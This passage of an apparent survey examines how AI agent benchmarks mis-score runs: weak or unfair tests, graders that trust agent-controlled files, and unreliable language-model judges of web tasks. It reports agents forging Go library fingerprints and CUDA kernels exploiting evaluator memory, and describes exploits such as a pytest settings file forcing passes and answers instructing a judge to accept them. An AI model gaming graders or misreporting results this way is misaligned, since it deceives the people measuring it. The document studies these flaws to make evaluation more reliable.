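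Most of the drop came from the model's first set of tests, which alone lowered scores by 10.3 points. Covering the missed lines lowered them by one more point, and the mutants by about three more. On a sample of 50 tasks, the drop also varied with the model that wrote the tests, at 19.4 points for GPT-5 and 15.9 points for GLM-4.7.

### When the new tests are unfair

A generated test can also be wrong and reject a correct patch. The minimum safeguard is to run the test on the reference patch. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model write tests to block known wrong patches in 11 tasks. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the reference patch. One expected a Django function to turn HTML codes back into ordinary characters, although the function does the reverse. Another language model, used as a judge, had read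 that test and approved it.

This safeguard catches broken tests but not overly specific ones. A test that demands the exact error message of the human fix will always pass on the human fix. The studies dealt with this in different ways:

| Study | Passing patches | Judged wrong | Main safeguard against unfair verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aleithan and colleagues | 251 from one agent | 31% | Three authors compared every patch with the human fix |
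| UTBoost, new tests only, as re-run for SWE-ABS | 11,041 from 30 agents | 1% | Two authors reviewed each disagreement between patches |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | 877 from three agents | 11%, extrapolated | A separate category for uncertain cases |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 from 30 agents | 20% | The authors inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks |

Even after the model had rewritten tests tied to the human fix, inspection for SWE-ABS found overly specific tests in 53 of 500 tasks, which were then corrected by hand. SWE-ABS reports this as an error rate of 10.6%. But 45 of those tasks are among the 251 in which the final tests reject at least one patch, so about 18% of the tasks behind the result needed correction by hand. Without the 53 tasks, the average drop is 11.2 points instead of 14.6.

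Some of the tests the SWE-ABS team kept are also open to dispute. By the team's summary, the Django issue asks for a change in how the framework passes on the password and does not mention numeric passwords. Whether the 25 patches are wrong depends on whether a number is a legitimate setting. Wang, Pradel and Liu could have put such a case in their uncertain category, but a test has to pass or fail it. The SWE-ABS figure of 20% falls between their 11% for certain errors and the 31% they would have reported if they had counted every uncertain patch as wrong. The two studies are therefore compatible, even though they examined different agents. A project's maintainers would have to decide whether to accept the disputed patches, and the research institute METR has asked some maintainers to review passing patches.

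### Wrong patches written on purpose

Rajan also had Claude Sonnet 4 try to write wrong patches that passed the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. If the first attempts failed, the model got up to two more rounds with the error logs. It succeeded on 9 tasks in the first round and 14 in all, which Rajan reports as 28.5%. On R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents, a single attempt per task succeeded on 4 of 16.

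The figure for SWE-bench Verified has two weaknesses. The 49 tasks are not a random sample of the benchmark, because they come from only two of its 12 projects, astropy and Django. Also, a patch counted as a success if it passed the tests, and the main evidence that it was wrong is that the model had been told to write a wrong one. Rajan does not describe a check by a person. However, a more persistent attacker or a stronger model might have found wrong patches for more of the tasks.

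These results show that the tests can accept a wrong patch, but they don't show that agents submit one. To look for a link, Rajan compared the pass rates of 134 SWE-bench leaderboard submissions on the 14 weak tasks and the 35 others. Pass rates were 25.64 points higher on the weak tasks. Comparing only tasks that OpenAI's screeners had put in the same difficulty group reduced the gap to 14.14 points. It was positive for 123 of the 134 submissions.

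Rajan reads this as evidence that models more often produce wrong patches that pass on weak tasks. That may be true, but weak tasks may also be easier. A bug that needs a small, simple fix often comes with a small, simple test, which makes the task easier both to solve properly and to pass with a wrong patch. The screeners' groups, which were based on roughly how long a fix would take a person, already explained almost half of the gap, and a finer measure of difficulty might explain more.

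The number of submissions also makes the result look more certain than it is. Rajan's 95% confidence interval of 11.8 to 16.5 points treats the 134 submissions as independent evidence, but they all attempted the same 49 tasks. If the 14 weak tasks happen to be easy, every submission will do well on them, and a hundred more submissions would show the same gap. The uncertainty depends on how much the tasks differ from one another. If the share of submissions that solve a task has a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, random groups of 14 and 35 tasks will often differ by 10 points and sometimes by nearly 20.

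The 14-point gap is what one would expect if weak tests inflate scores, but it doesn't show that they do or by how much. Finding that out requires regrading the submitted patches with better tests, as SWE-ABS did, or reading the patches.

### Weak tests in SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. A day later, an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks appeared, and Claude had done much of the analysis. The most common fault it found was lenient tests, many of which barely checked the required behaviour. It described a related fault as equally common, in which the written requirements went far beyond what the tests checked.

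One example is a task from NodeBB, a program for running internet forums, that asks for a way to register with an invitation instead of an email address. Both tests that cover registration still supply an email address, so neither checks the new feature. The auditor suspected that the benchmark's builders had accepted any code change that also changed test files. NodeBB's developers had only adjusted old tests to fit a function's new form. Such a test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, so it meets the usual condition for including a task, even though it doesn't check what the task asks for.

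The audit relied on a language model's reading of the tasks and did not run wrong patches to confirm that they passed. SWE-ABS did run new tests on 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that at least one leaderboard agent had solved. Scores on these tasks fell by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified. The best agent had solved only 45.9% of SWE-Bench Pro, so a hard benchmark can still have weak tests.

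By contrast, Dan and colleagues list only 34 of the 731 public tasks under insufficient tests. Part of the difference comes from how they counted, since they put each task in one category, according to the main change they made to it. Their search method also matters, because the audit for untested behaviour compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference patch without running anything. Reading can reveal that a whole feature lacks a test, as in flipt, but it is less likely to reveal that a test never tries a number as a password.

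Their engineers discarded 33 of the 34 tasks and added a single check to the other, but wrote no new tests. The 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 therefore still depend almost entirely on the developers' original tests. Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of them, but some of its patches may still be wrong in ways that only stricter tests would reveal.

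## Graders that trust what the agent controls

Even a thorough test can pass a wrong solution if the agent can change how the test runs or the result it reports. The agent can do this when a benchmark grades in the container the agent has just used, or reads the result from a file or log the agent could have written.

### Grading in the agent's container

Reusing the agent's container is convenient because it already holds the project and its dependencies, and harnesses usually protect the tests. The original SWE-Bench Pro harness restored the test files before running them, so an agent gained nothing by rewriting a test. But it did not restore the programs that run the tests. Dan and colleagues describe a scripted agent that gets full marks from this harness without changing the source code, by replacing the Python program with one that always reports success.

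SWE-bench passes only the agent's patch to the grader, which rules out this particular trick. But a patch can add files, and pytest, which runs the tests of many Python projects, automatically loads certain settings files that can alter the results it reports. The harness resets only the files that belong to the human developers' tests, so a settings file that the agent added stays in place. Wang and colleagues found that a nine-line file of this kind makes almost every task pass. Grading in a fresh container would not help, because the file is part of the patch.

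### Eight kinds of flaw

Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed known cases of reward hacking and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes. Their examples include AgentBench, a collection of very different tasks; MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions; and FrontierSWE, a set of 17 difficult programming tasks.

| Flaw class | What goes wrong | Example |
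| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment | SWE-bench Verified: a settings file in the patch can rewrite the test results |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the correct answers | NetArena: the public repository contains the answer key |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs text from the agent as program code | AgentBench: an answer to a database task can reprogram the grader to pass all later tasks |
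| Instructions to the judge | A language-model judge cannot tell the agent's answer from its own instructions | WebArena: an answer can tell the judge to accept it |
| Weak string matching | The grader only checks whether the right words appear somewhere in the answer | WebArena: one long list of common answers passes many tasks |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader checks something easier than success | MLE-bench: a submission that crashes the scoring code gets no score, and later steps do not treat this as a failure |
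| Trust in untrusted output | The grader accepts a result that the agent could have produced | FrontierSWE: the harness reads the score from a file that the agent can write in advance |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has rights that the task does not require | AgentBench: the container can control the software that runs containers on the host computer |

The classes overlap. The paper uses SWE-bench Verified as its example of an isolation failure, but its list of major flaws puts the benchmark under trust in untrusted output, because the harness accepts a report that the agent's file has altered. Excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark alone, but they make other flaws more serious. In AgentBench, for example, an agent that had taken over the grader could then take over the computer running the grader.

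BenchJack looks for these flaws in three stages. A coding agent first works out how the benchmark starts, how it grades, and where the tested agent's output enters the grader. It then checks for the eight classes of flaw and records each one it finds, with the tasks affected. Finally, it builds an exploit meant to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The exploit must start the benchmark the official way, use a default or minimal agent, and rely only on what a model could see and do during a run.

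BenchJack reported 219 flaws across ten benchmarks and built a working exploit for each benchmark. On nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld and WebArena, the exploit achieved a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. On AgentBench, the exploit passed all the database tasks but scored below 90% overall.

The number of flaws is a poor measure of how easy a benchmark is to exploit. Most flaws affect either one task or all of them, and a single flaw that affects all tasks is enough for a near-perfect score. BenchJack found fewer isolation failures than flaws of some other classes, but they were among the major flaws in four of the ten benchmarks. The same was true of trust in untrusted output. The exploits confirm only the flaws they use, and the only evidence for the rest of the 219 is a language model's reading of the code.

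### Exposure is not inflation

A near-perfect exploit score shows how vulnerable a benchmark is, but not how much any published score was inflated. BenchJack had the grader's source code, instructions to avoid doing the tasks, and repeated chances to improve its attack. An ordinary agent gets a description of the task, often cannot see the grader, and may never look for an exploit.

Published scores also put an upper bound on how often agents can have used such an exploit. An agent that regularly used one that works on every task would have scored close to 100%, but GPT-5 scored 23.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5 could still have used one on a few tasks, but this would have inflated its score by at most 23.3 points. A score of 95% leaves much more room for inflation, so exploitable graders become a bigger concern as agents improve.

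At least one of the exploits may also require more control than an ordinary agent has. In the paper's attack on WebArena, a stand-in for the language model answers both the agent's requests and the judge's. Someone setting up the evaluation can arrange this, but an agent working on a website normally can't control which model judges it.

The findings matter more for benchmarks that double as training environments, where a model that stumbles on an exploit is rewarded for it. When BenchJack's developers tried to repair the benchmarks, those where the agent and grader shared an environment were the hardest to fix.

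In a few cases, someone has examined ordinary runs or graded them again without the flaw.

### Forged dependencies

When Dan and colleagues cut off network access in SWE-Bench Pro V2 to prevent copying, agents could no longer download libraries, and some forged the missing ones.

The reported cases involve Go, a programming language whose tools cache downloaded libraries and check them against a list of fingerprints. In three tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash either made up entries in the list or edited the cache directly. Claude Opus 5 and Inkling, an openly available model, forged a version of a library and added a made-up fingerprint for it.

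All of these runs passed when the tests ran in the agent's container, where the forged files were still in place. The team then regraded each run by saving the agent's changes to the project as a patch, applying the patch to a fresh copy of the task's container, and running the same tests there. The forged runs failed because the patch did not include the forged files.

For each of the 642 tasks, at least one of the systems tested found a solution, so a legitimate solution was possible even without the missing library.

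The effect on scores was small. Gemini's three tasks would have added about half a percentage point to its score of 94.9%. More interestingly, agents used the second weakness after the team had closed the first. With network access, they could have downloaded the library and would have had no reason to forge it.

Grading in a clean container catches only changes outside the patch. An agent can still get an imitation of the library into the container by including it in the patch. The team therefore also searches patches for fingerprints of libraries that the container does not have, instructions to load a library from inside the patch, and large new folders that resemble an outside library.

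A shared container can also cause false failures. When the team compared three scaffolds, it graded each run in the agent's own container. Two of the scaffolds included a different copy of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt part of the project with that copy, and the grader then crashed and recorded a failure. The team also found that compiled files left over from the agent's work could make the grader test the old code instead of the agent's fix.

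The same principle applies to benchmarks that measure a number instead of running tests. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning results. A separate agent computes the scores with a standard program instead of the competing agent's code, and the competing agent cannot reach the test data.

### Sakana AI's speed-ups

The best-known case of a grader inflating a published result involves the speed of code produced by the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. The system uses language models to convert code written with PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, into faster CUDA kernels, which are small programs for Nvidia's graphics processors.

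*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reported the company's claim that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch on common operations. The speedups on whole neural networks were much smaller, 1.24 times for one image model and 1.4 times for another. Sakana AI had already discarded some early results because the system had reused the output of a previous PyTorch run.

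Sakana AI's evaluation used KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 neural network tasks. KernelBench runs a kernel on random inputs, compares its output with PyTorch's, and measures how long it takes. Outsiders then failed to reproduce the speed-ups. In a statement that Halfacree quotes, the company admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", avoided the correctness check in a number of cases, and found other loopholes in the tasks. The company apologised and said it was revising its paper and results.

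*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that KernelBench left the correct output in the graphics processor's memory, so a kernel could get it by reading beyond its own part of the memory. *KernelBench v0.1*, by the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a simpler case in which a kernel that does nothing still passes because the grader reads the output from a reused area of memory.

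A kernel that copies its answer or does nothing is also very fast. This made the flaw particularly damaging for Sakana AI's system, which generated many kernels, tested them, and used the best ones as starting points for new ones. A kernel that passed without doing the work would rank above those that did it, so the search for speed led to such kernels without anyone designing an attack.

It is unclear how much of the claimed speed-up was real. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, summarising a Nikkei Asia report, quotes the company's chief executive as expecting a gain "closer to the 10% to 100% level". That would make the kernels 1.1 to 2 times as fast as PyTorch.

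Seven months after the announcement, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) presented a new version of the system in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. Its average speed-up on 200 KernelBench tasks was 3.13 times, or 1.49 times after they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated. Loopholes had given some kernels false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

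These tasks have problems besides reused memory. Lange and colleagues cite METR's finding that about 40 of them have faults. Some compare the kernel with an inefficient PyTorch version, so even an ordinary kernel looks fast. Others produce numbers so small that a wrong answer can fall within the allowed error, or outputs that hardly change when the inputs do.

About three-quarters of the average gain over PyTorch disappeared when the tasks were excluded. These averages come from a new run, so they do not correct the February claims. The system might also average something other than 1.49 on all 200 tasks with the flaws repaired, because excluding a task removes any real speed-up on it.

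Zhu and colleagues checked the original kernels for correctness instead of speed and concluded that KernelBench had overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. The benchmark's random tests change the input's values but never its shape or memory layout, so a kernel that works for only one shape or layout can pass. How serious this is depends on the kernel's purpose. Someone replacing a PyTorch operation would expect the kernel to handle inputs of different sizes, but a kernel written for one fixed network might never receive them.

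### Credit for doing nothing

Some graders give credit for very little work, and an agent can benefit without looking for a loophole. For example, UTBoost found that SWE-bench's harness misread test logs. Zhu and colleagues found more examples using a checklist they compiled from earlier studies and their own experience building benchmarks.

The checklist distinguishes two conditions. Task validity means an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means the grader passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task, which is close to what Dan and colleagues call a valid task. Of the ten benchmarks Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity.

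The clearest example is τ-bench, which tests agents on customer requests to an airline and a shop. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, but the grader checks only that the booking data is unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by a GPT-4o agent that tried to do them.

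Zhu and colleagues describe this as overestimating performance by 38%, but that is the score of an agent that does nothing, and the GPT-4o agent's score may have been inflated by a different amount. The grader passes an agent that gives up in confusion as well as one that reads the rules and refuses a forbidden change, though only the second has earned it.

These tasks still have some value, because an agent fails them if it changes something it should have left alone. The GPT-4o agent must have failed some of them this way, since passing them all would have given it a score of at least 38%. A fair estimate of the inflation would require reading the agent's passing runs on the impossible tasks and counting those in which it had no good reason to refuse.

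τ-bench has a smaller flaw of the same sort. In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks, the grader searches the agent's reply for a piece of text from the database. An agent that simply outputs the whole database will pass. WebArena also ignores irrelevant material around a correct answer, and on tasks whose answer is "N/A", its language-model judge accepts an empty reply. Zhu and colleagues put the overestimate for WebArena at between 1.4% and 5.2%.

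Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark based on paid freelance programming work, without solving anything. The benchmark kept its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could access. The password prevented the agent from reading the tests but not from replacing them. Like BenchJack's results, this finding shows that the benchmark could be exploited. They do not claim that any published SWE-Lancer score was obtained that way.

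The same difficulty affects a finding that a score was too low. Thirteen of the 46 Chrome browser tasks in OSWorld had stopped working because the websites they use had changed. Zhu and colleagues conclude that this lowered the UI-TARS agent's score by 28 percentage points. But 13 out of 46 is also 28%, so the figure is right only if the agent would pass all 13 tasks once they were repaired.

Their work on CVE-Bench comes closer to measuring inflation, because they compared agents' results before and after repairing the grader. The benchmark asks agents to break into web applications with known security holes. In one type of attack, the agent inserts a delay into a database query and learns about the data from how long the response takes. The grader looked for the delay instruction in the database's log, where it can appear even if the database never carries it out. An agent could therefore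 pass without a successful attack, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated performance by 32.5 percentage points.

Another CVE-Bench task requires the agent to make the web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether something had contacted the server, so the agent could pass by contacting it directly from its own container. The developers noticed the flaw because agents had, suspiciously, succeeded at this attack in every trial run. After the developers blocked direct access, the agents' success rate fell by 10%.

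## Language-model judges of web and computer-use tasks

Many web tasks have no test that a grader could run and no single right answer, so a language model often decides whether a run succeeded. For example, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) could list all the correct answers for only 22.3% of the tasks in *WebVoyager*, a widely used benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites such as Amazon and Google Flights. The other tasks ask for a summary, have too many acceptable answers to list, or depend on something that changes, such as the price of a flight. The researchers also have no access to Amazon's database, so they cannot use it to check what an agent did.

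For their main results, He and colleagues had people grade such runs from the screenshots. This takes too long to repeat for every new agent, so they also tried GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, as the judge. On 300 tasks, it agreed with the human verdict 85.3% of the time.

### What the judge receives

The WebVoyager judge receives the task, the agent's final answer and the last few screenshots of the run, but not the log of what the agent clicked and typed. It returns a verdict of success or failure.

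*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a judge called WebJudge. A model first lists the requirements stated in the task. It then rates every screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps those rated 3 or higher. Finally, it uses the requirements, the selected screenshots and the action log to decide whether the agent completed the task. WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer because some agents don't give one and because agents make things up in it.

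A judge that is given only an agent's screenshots and actions, and not its final answer, may pass a run in which the agent found the right page but told the user the wrong thing.

### How a failed run passes

A judge that receives the agent's answer can accept its claims without checking them. In an example from Xue and colleagues, the agent Browser Use was asked to find Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan. It said it had found some near Kentwood, but the cars it listed were in Wisconsin and California. Xue and colleagues found that invented answers like this were a main reason the WebVoyager judge counted failed runs as successes.

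Long runs are also harder to judge. Operator, OpenAI's web agent, often produced more than 100 screenshots per task. A judge that receives only the final screenshot misses earlier errors, and one given dozens at once has to find the screenshot that matters. Xue and colleagues tested a judge of each type on Operator's runs, and both agreed less with people as the runs got longer.

Judges can also overlook a condition that the agent did not meet. When asked for used Mercedes cars from 2004 to 2012, Operator set the filter to 2001 to 2012, and the resulting page would look right at a glance. WebJudge's instructions therefore require the filter to match the task exactly. They also require the judge to fail an agent that types all the requirements into a search box instead of using filters, even though this can sometimes find the right item.

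Some answers are plausible but have no support on any page the agent visited. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent listed the services at some UPS parcel points. The services sounded normal, and a human annotator initially gave credit for them, but none of the screenshots showed them.

Finally, the answer can contain text meant to influence the judge, as in the attack on WebArena's judge by Wang and colleagues. Withholding the final answer from the judge removes the easiest way to do this, but an agent could also type such text into a page that later appears in a screenshot the judge sees.

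### People re-score six agents

Xue and colleagues also built a benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites, and ran six agents on it. At least two people judged each run, and a third settled disagreements. Operator succeeded on 61.3% of the tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3%. The other four, including Browser Use, succeeded on 28% to 31%. The developers of Operator and Browser Use had reported close to 90% on WebVoyager.

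The judge accounts for only part of this difference, because the WebVoyager tasks are also easier. Xue and colleagues wrote an agent that makes one Google search and opens a result, and it solved 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from the new benchmark. *Emergence WebVoyager* offers a closer comparison because it is based on WebVoyager, but it sets clear rules for wording the tasks and judging the runs. Its human annotators agreed on 95.9% of verdicts. Operator scored 68.6% on it, roughly 20 points below the original claim.

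On the new benchmark, the WebVoyager judge running on GPT-4o agreed with people on only 73.9% of verdicts, averaged over five agents. For the Browser Use agent, agreement was 71.3%. People judged 70% of that agent's runs to be failures, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have agreed with them almost as often.

WebJudge did better, with an average agreement of 83.6% when running on GPT-4o and 85.7% when running on o4-mini, a reasoning model. The GPT-4o version scored all six agents higher than people did, by 7.8 points on average, while the o4-mini version scored all six lower, by 3.8 points on average.

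### Why 85% agreement can hide a doubled score

The agreement figure adds up two kinds of error that have opposite effects on the score. The false-pass rate is the share of failed runs that the judge passes, and the false-fail rate is the share of successful runs that it fails. The inflation is

inflation = (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate − true rate × false-fail rate

Suppose a judge wrongly passes 15% of failed runs and wrongly fails 15% of successful ones. It will agree with people on 85% of verdicts, whichever agent it judges. If a weak agent solves 20 of 200 tasks, the judge passes 17 of the 20 successful runs and 27 of the 180 failed ones. The agent's score is 44 out of 200, or 22%, although it solved only 10% of the tasks.

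A strong agent that solves 180 of the 200 tasks gets 153 correct passes and 3 false ones from the same judge, so it scores 78% instead of 90%. The weak agent's score more than doubles because each of its many failed runs is a chance for a false pass. The gap between the two agents shrinks from 80 points to 56.

Published figures sometimes let us work out a judge's false-pass and false-fail rates. For Browser Use, people judged 30.0% of runs successful, while WebJudge with GPT-4o passed 40.1%, with 81.4% agreement. The judge was therefore wrong on 18.6% of the tasks, and false passes outnumbered false fails by 10.1 percentage points. This gives about 43 false passes and 13 false fails among the 300 tasks. The judge passed about 20% of the failed runs, and more than a third of its passes were false.

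High agreement is also easy to achieve when nearly all runs fail. A judge that marked every run as a failure would agree with people on 90% of the weak agent's runs. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa as well, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

### Microsoft's verifier

Rosset and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase, tried to build a judge with a very low false-pass rate. Their Universal Verifier first writes criteria from the task alone. In earlier versions, a single model call wrote the criteria and scored the run, and it tended to produce criteria that the agent had met. The verifier then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and scores the run twice, with and without them, to catch the agent's unfounded claims. A separate step checks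 for unrequested actions, such as adding a product to the cart when the user asked only for a comparison. Judging a run with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls.

The team compared the judges on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model that operates a web browser. Microsoft's own annotators labelled 140 runs, and annotators hired through Browserbase labelled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web.

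| Judge | Model | False-pass / false-fail rate, 140 runs | False-pass / false-fail rate, 106 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-4o | 45% / 24% | 60% / 12% |
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% / 44% | 28% / 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% / 33% | 40% / 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% / 57% | 26% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% / 32% | 8% / 31% |

Switching the older judges to a newer model made them stricter but not much more accurate, because they also failed more of the successful runs. On the 106 runs, the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o matched the human verdict 48% of the time. Its error rates imply that it passed about 65% of the runs, while people passed about 17%.

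WebJudge with o4-mini agreed with people on 64% of these runs, compared with 85.7% in Xue and colleagues' own study, although both studies used tasks from the same benchmark. They used different agents and labeled the runs differently. Xue and colleagues' annotators judged from the actions and screenshots, the same evidence WebJudge uses. Rosset and colleagues also counted a run as a failure if its final answer contradicted the screenshots, an error that WebJudge isn't designed to find.

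The verifier's reported results probably overstate its accuracy. The lead developer refined it over 32 experiments, measuring its agreement with human labels each time, and the team used the 140 runs for this kind of comparison. The labels for the 106 runs are a more serious problem, because annotators first judged each run on their own but could change their labels after seeing the verifier's verdict. They changed 34 labels, 31 of them from success to failure, and the table uses the revised labels. Against the original labels, the verifier's false-pass rate was 5%, but its false-fail rate was 62%.

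The published error rates imply that the annotators passed about 28% of the runs before seeing the verifier's reasoning. Some of the changes they made to their labels afterward were clearly right. One annotator had passed a run that was supposed to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911, and the verifier pointed out a cheaper one in the same search results. But people may also defer to a detailed explanation that is wrong. Showing some annotators deliberately wrong verdicts would have measured this. The WebVoyager judge more than doubled Fara-7B's score even when compared with the annotators' original labels.

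Rosset and colleagues also used the verifier to re-score larger sets of runs that the benchmarks' own judges had scored. On WebVoyager, Fara-7B's score fell from 74.6% to 37.9% and GPT-5's from 90.6% to 71.0%. On Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5's score fell from 62.0% to 48.6%.

These drops overstate the inflation if the verifier marks about a third of successful runs as failures. Correcting Fara-7B's 37.9% for the verifier's error rates on the 140 runs gives a true rate of about 55%, so the original score would be about 20 points too high instead of 37. The same correction puts GPT-5 above 100%, so the verifier must mark a smaller share of GPT-5's successful runs as failures. A judge's error rates for one agent do not necessarily apply to another, which makes it hard to correct existing leaderboard scores.

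Newer judges still pass many failed runs. *VeriCUA* (2026) reports that a model judging from images had a false-pass rate of 15.4% on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of smartphone tasks, and 27.9% on OSWorld. VeriCUA's own verifier inspects the application before writing its checks and can decline to give a verdict. Its false-pass rate on AndroidWorld was 7.7%, but it reached a verdict on only 82% of the runs.

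### String matching in WebArena

WebArena's grader inspects the site itself when a task changes something, but it mostly compares text when a task asks for information. According to *WebChoreArena* (2025), a later benchmark that uses the same method, the answer must match the stored one exactly, contain it, or be judged by a language model to have the same meaning.

Wang and colleagues exploited the "contains" rule with a long list of common answers. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a commercial agent, counts 176 WebArena tasks that use this rule and 45 that require an exact match. *TimeWarp* (2026), another web benchmark, compares whole words, so an answer of "100" does not pass when the correct answer is "10".

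WebArena's rules, though, reject more good runs than they pass bad ones. Xue and colleagues report a comparison of the rules with the expert labels in *AgentRewardBench*, a collection of 1,302 runs. According to the experts, about 21% of the runs that WebArena's grader passed were failures, and the grader rejected 46% of the successful runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 30.8% by the rules and 55.1% by the experts' labels. The experts may have been lenient, since Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 runs from the collection that had counted as successes and rejected 8 of them. Even if the experts were wrong about the same share of Claude's successes, its score would still be about 40%.

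The software company ServiceNow made *WebArena Verified*, a corrected version of the benchmark, by auditing all 812 tasks, clarifying ambiguous instructions and repairing faulty answers. The new grader compares answers as numbers, dates or names instead of searching for text. The agent has to fill in a form that states what kind of operation it performed, whether it succeeded, and what it found. If a task is impossible, the agent must give a specific reason, such as that the item does not exist, whereas WebArena accepted "N/A". For tasks that change a website, the grader checks the site's underlying data. According to the paper, the corrections reduced false fails by about 11% for the one agent it tested. Its abstract gives no such figure for false passes.

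The corrected grader also assumes that agents make some changes by sending a particular request from the browser to the website, and it looks for that request to confirm them. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent called Baya that can create the requested forum post without sending that request. The new grader would fail it even though the post exists, so the developers went back to WebArena's original checks for such tasks.

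Surfer 2 replaced WebArena's text comparison with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. This tolerates differences in wording and prevents a long answer from passing merely because it contains the right word. But five copies of one model are likely to share mistakes, and voting only removes mistakes that vary between copies. A company that replaces the grader for its own agent also makes the agent's score hard to compare with others.

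Some audits examine only failures. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) had people review every failed run on a 165-task version of WebArena and change the verdict if the agent had demonstrably completed the task, so the corrected scores can only go up. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, also sampled only failed runs, and they state that their audit cannot estimate false passes. They found that 5 of 23 WebArena failures and 10 of 57 OSWorld failures had been scored incorrectly.

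### Scripts in OSWorld

OSWorld's scripts avoid the weaknesses of a model judge, but someone has to decide for each task what the script should check. Epoch AI had one researcher examine every task and another review a random sample, and concluded that about 10% of the tasks have serious errors.

Some scripts check too little. In one task, the user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The sheet starts at 260%, and the script checks only that the zoom level has decreased, so an agent that zooms out to an unreadable 10% passes. Other scripts can reject correct work. One task asks for rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of the next month, but its script also requires pick-up and return at noon, which the user never mentioned. In a third task, the stored answer to a calculation appears to be wrong, so the script would reject the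 right number.

About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent should say so. An agent that gave up on every task would presumably pass these impossible ones, as with τ-bench's forbidden requests.

A pass may also show a different skill from the one a reader expects. OSWorld's scripts check the final state but not how the agent reached it. Epoch AI estimates that an agent can do 15% of the tasks with only a command line, and can replace much of the mouse work in another 30% with short programs. A program that fills in the blank cells of a spreadsheet does what the user asked, so counting it as a success is wrong only if the benchmark was meant to test the use of a graphical interface.

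XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced a major revision of OSWorld's tasks in July 2025, which changed most of the instructions and scripts, according to Epoch AI. The lab has since changed the instructions of another 10% of tasks. Repairing an impossible task raises scores even though the agents haven't improved. About 10% of tasks also depend on live websites and can break at any time. One script looks for elements at exact positions in a TripAdvisor page, so a redesign of the site would make the task unsolvable.

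Epoch AI wrote its review when the best agents scored almost 70%. The leading agent had reached 90.2% by August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results. If about 10% of the tasks are still faulty, differences between the top agents may depend on which of them happen to meet the faulty scripts' criteria.

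## Audits that read tasks and runs

Generating new tests and paying people to re-score runs both have to be done again for every benchmark. Language models can do part of this work because they can read thousands of tasks and trajectories, more than a person would get through. A task audit examines the instructions, files and tests before any agent has run, and a run audit examines the trajectories afterwards. A task audit can uncover a flaw that no agent has used yet, but only a run audit can show that an agent benefited from one.

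### Auditing 34,285 tasks

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task-audit pipeline called Auto Benchmark Audit. The team ran it on 168 benchmarks. Some were chosen because at least two recent model releases had cited them, and the rest came from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference.

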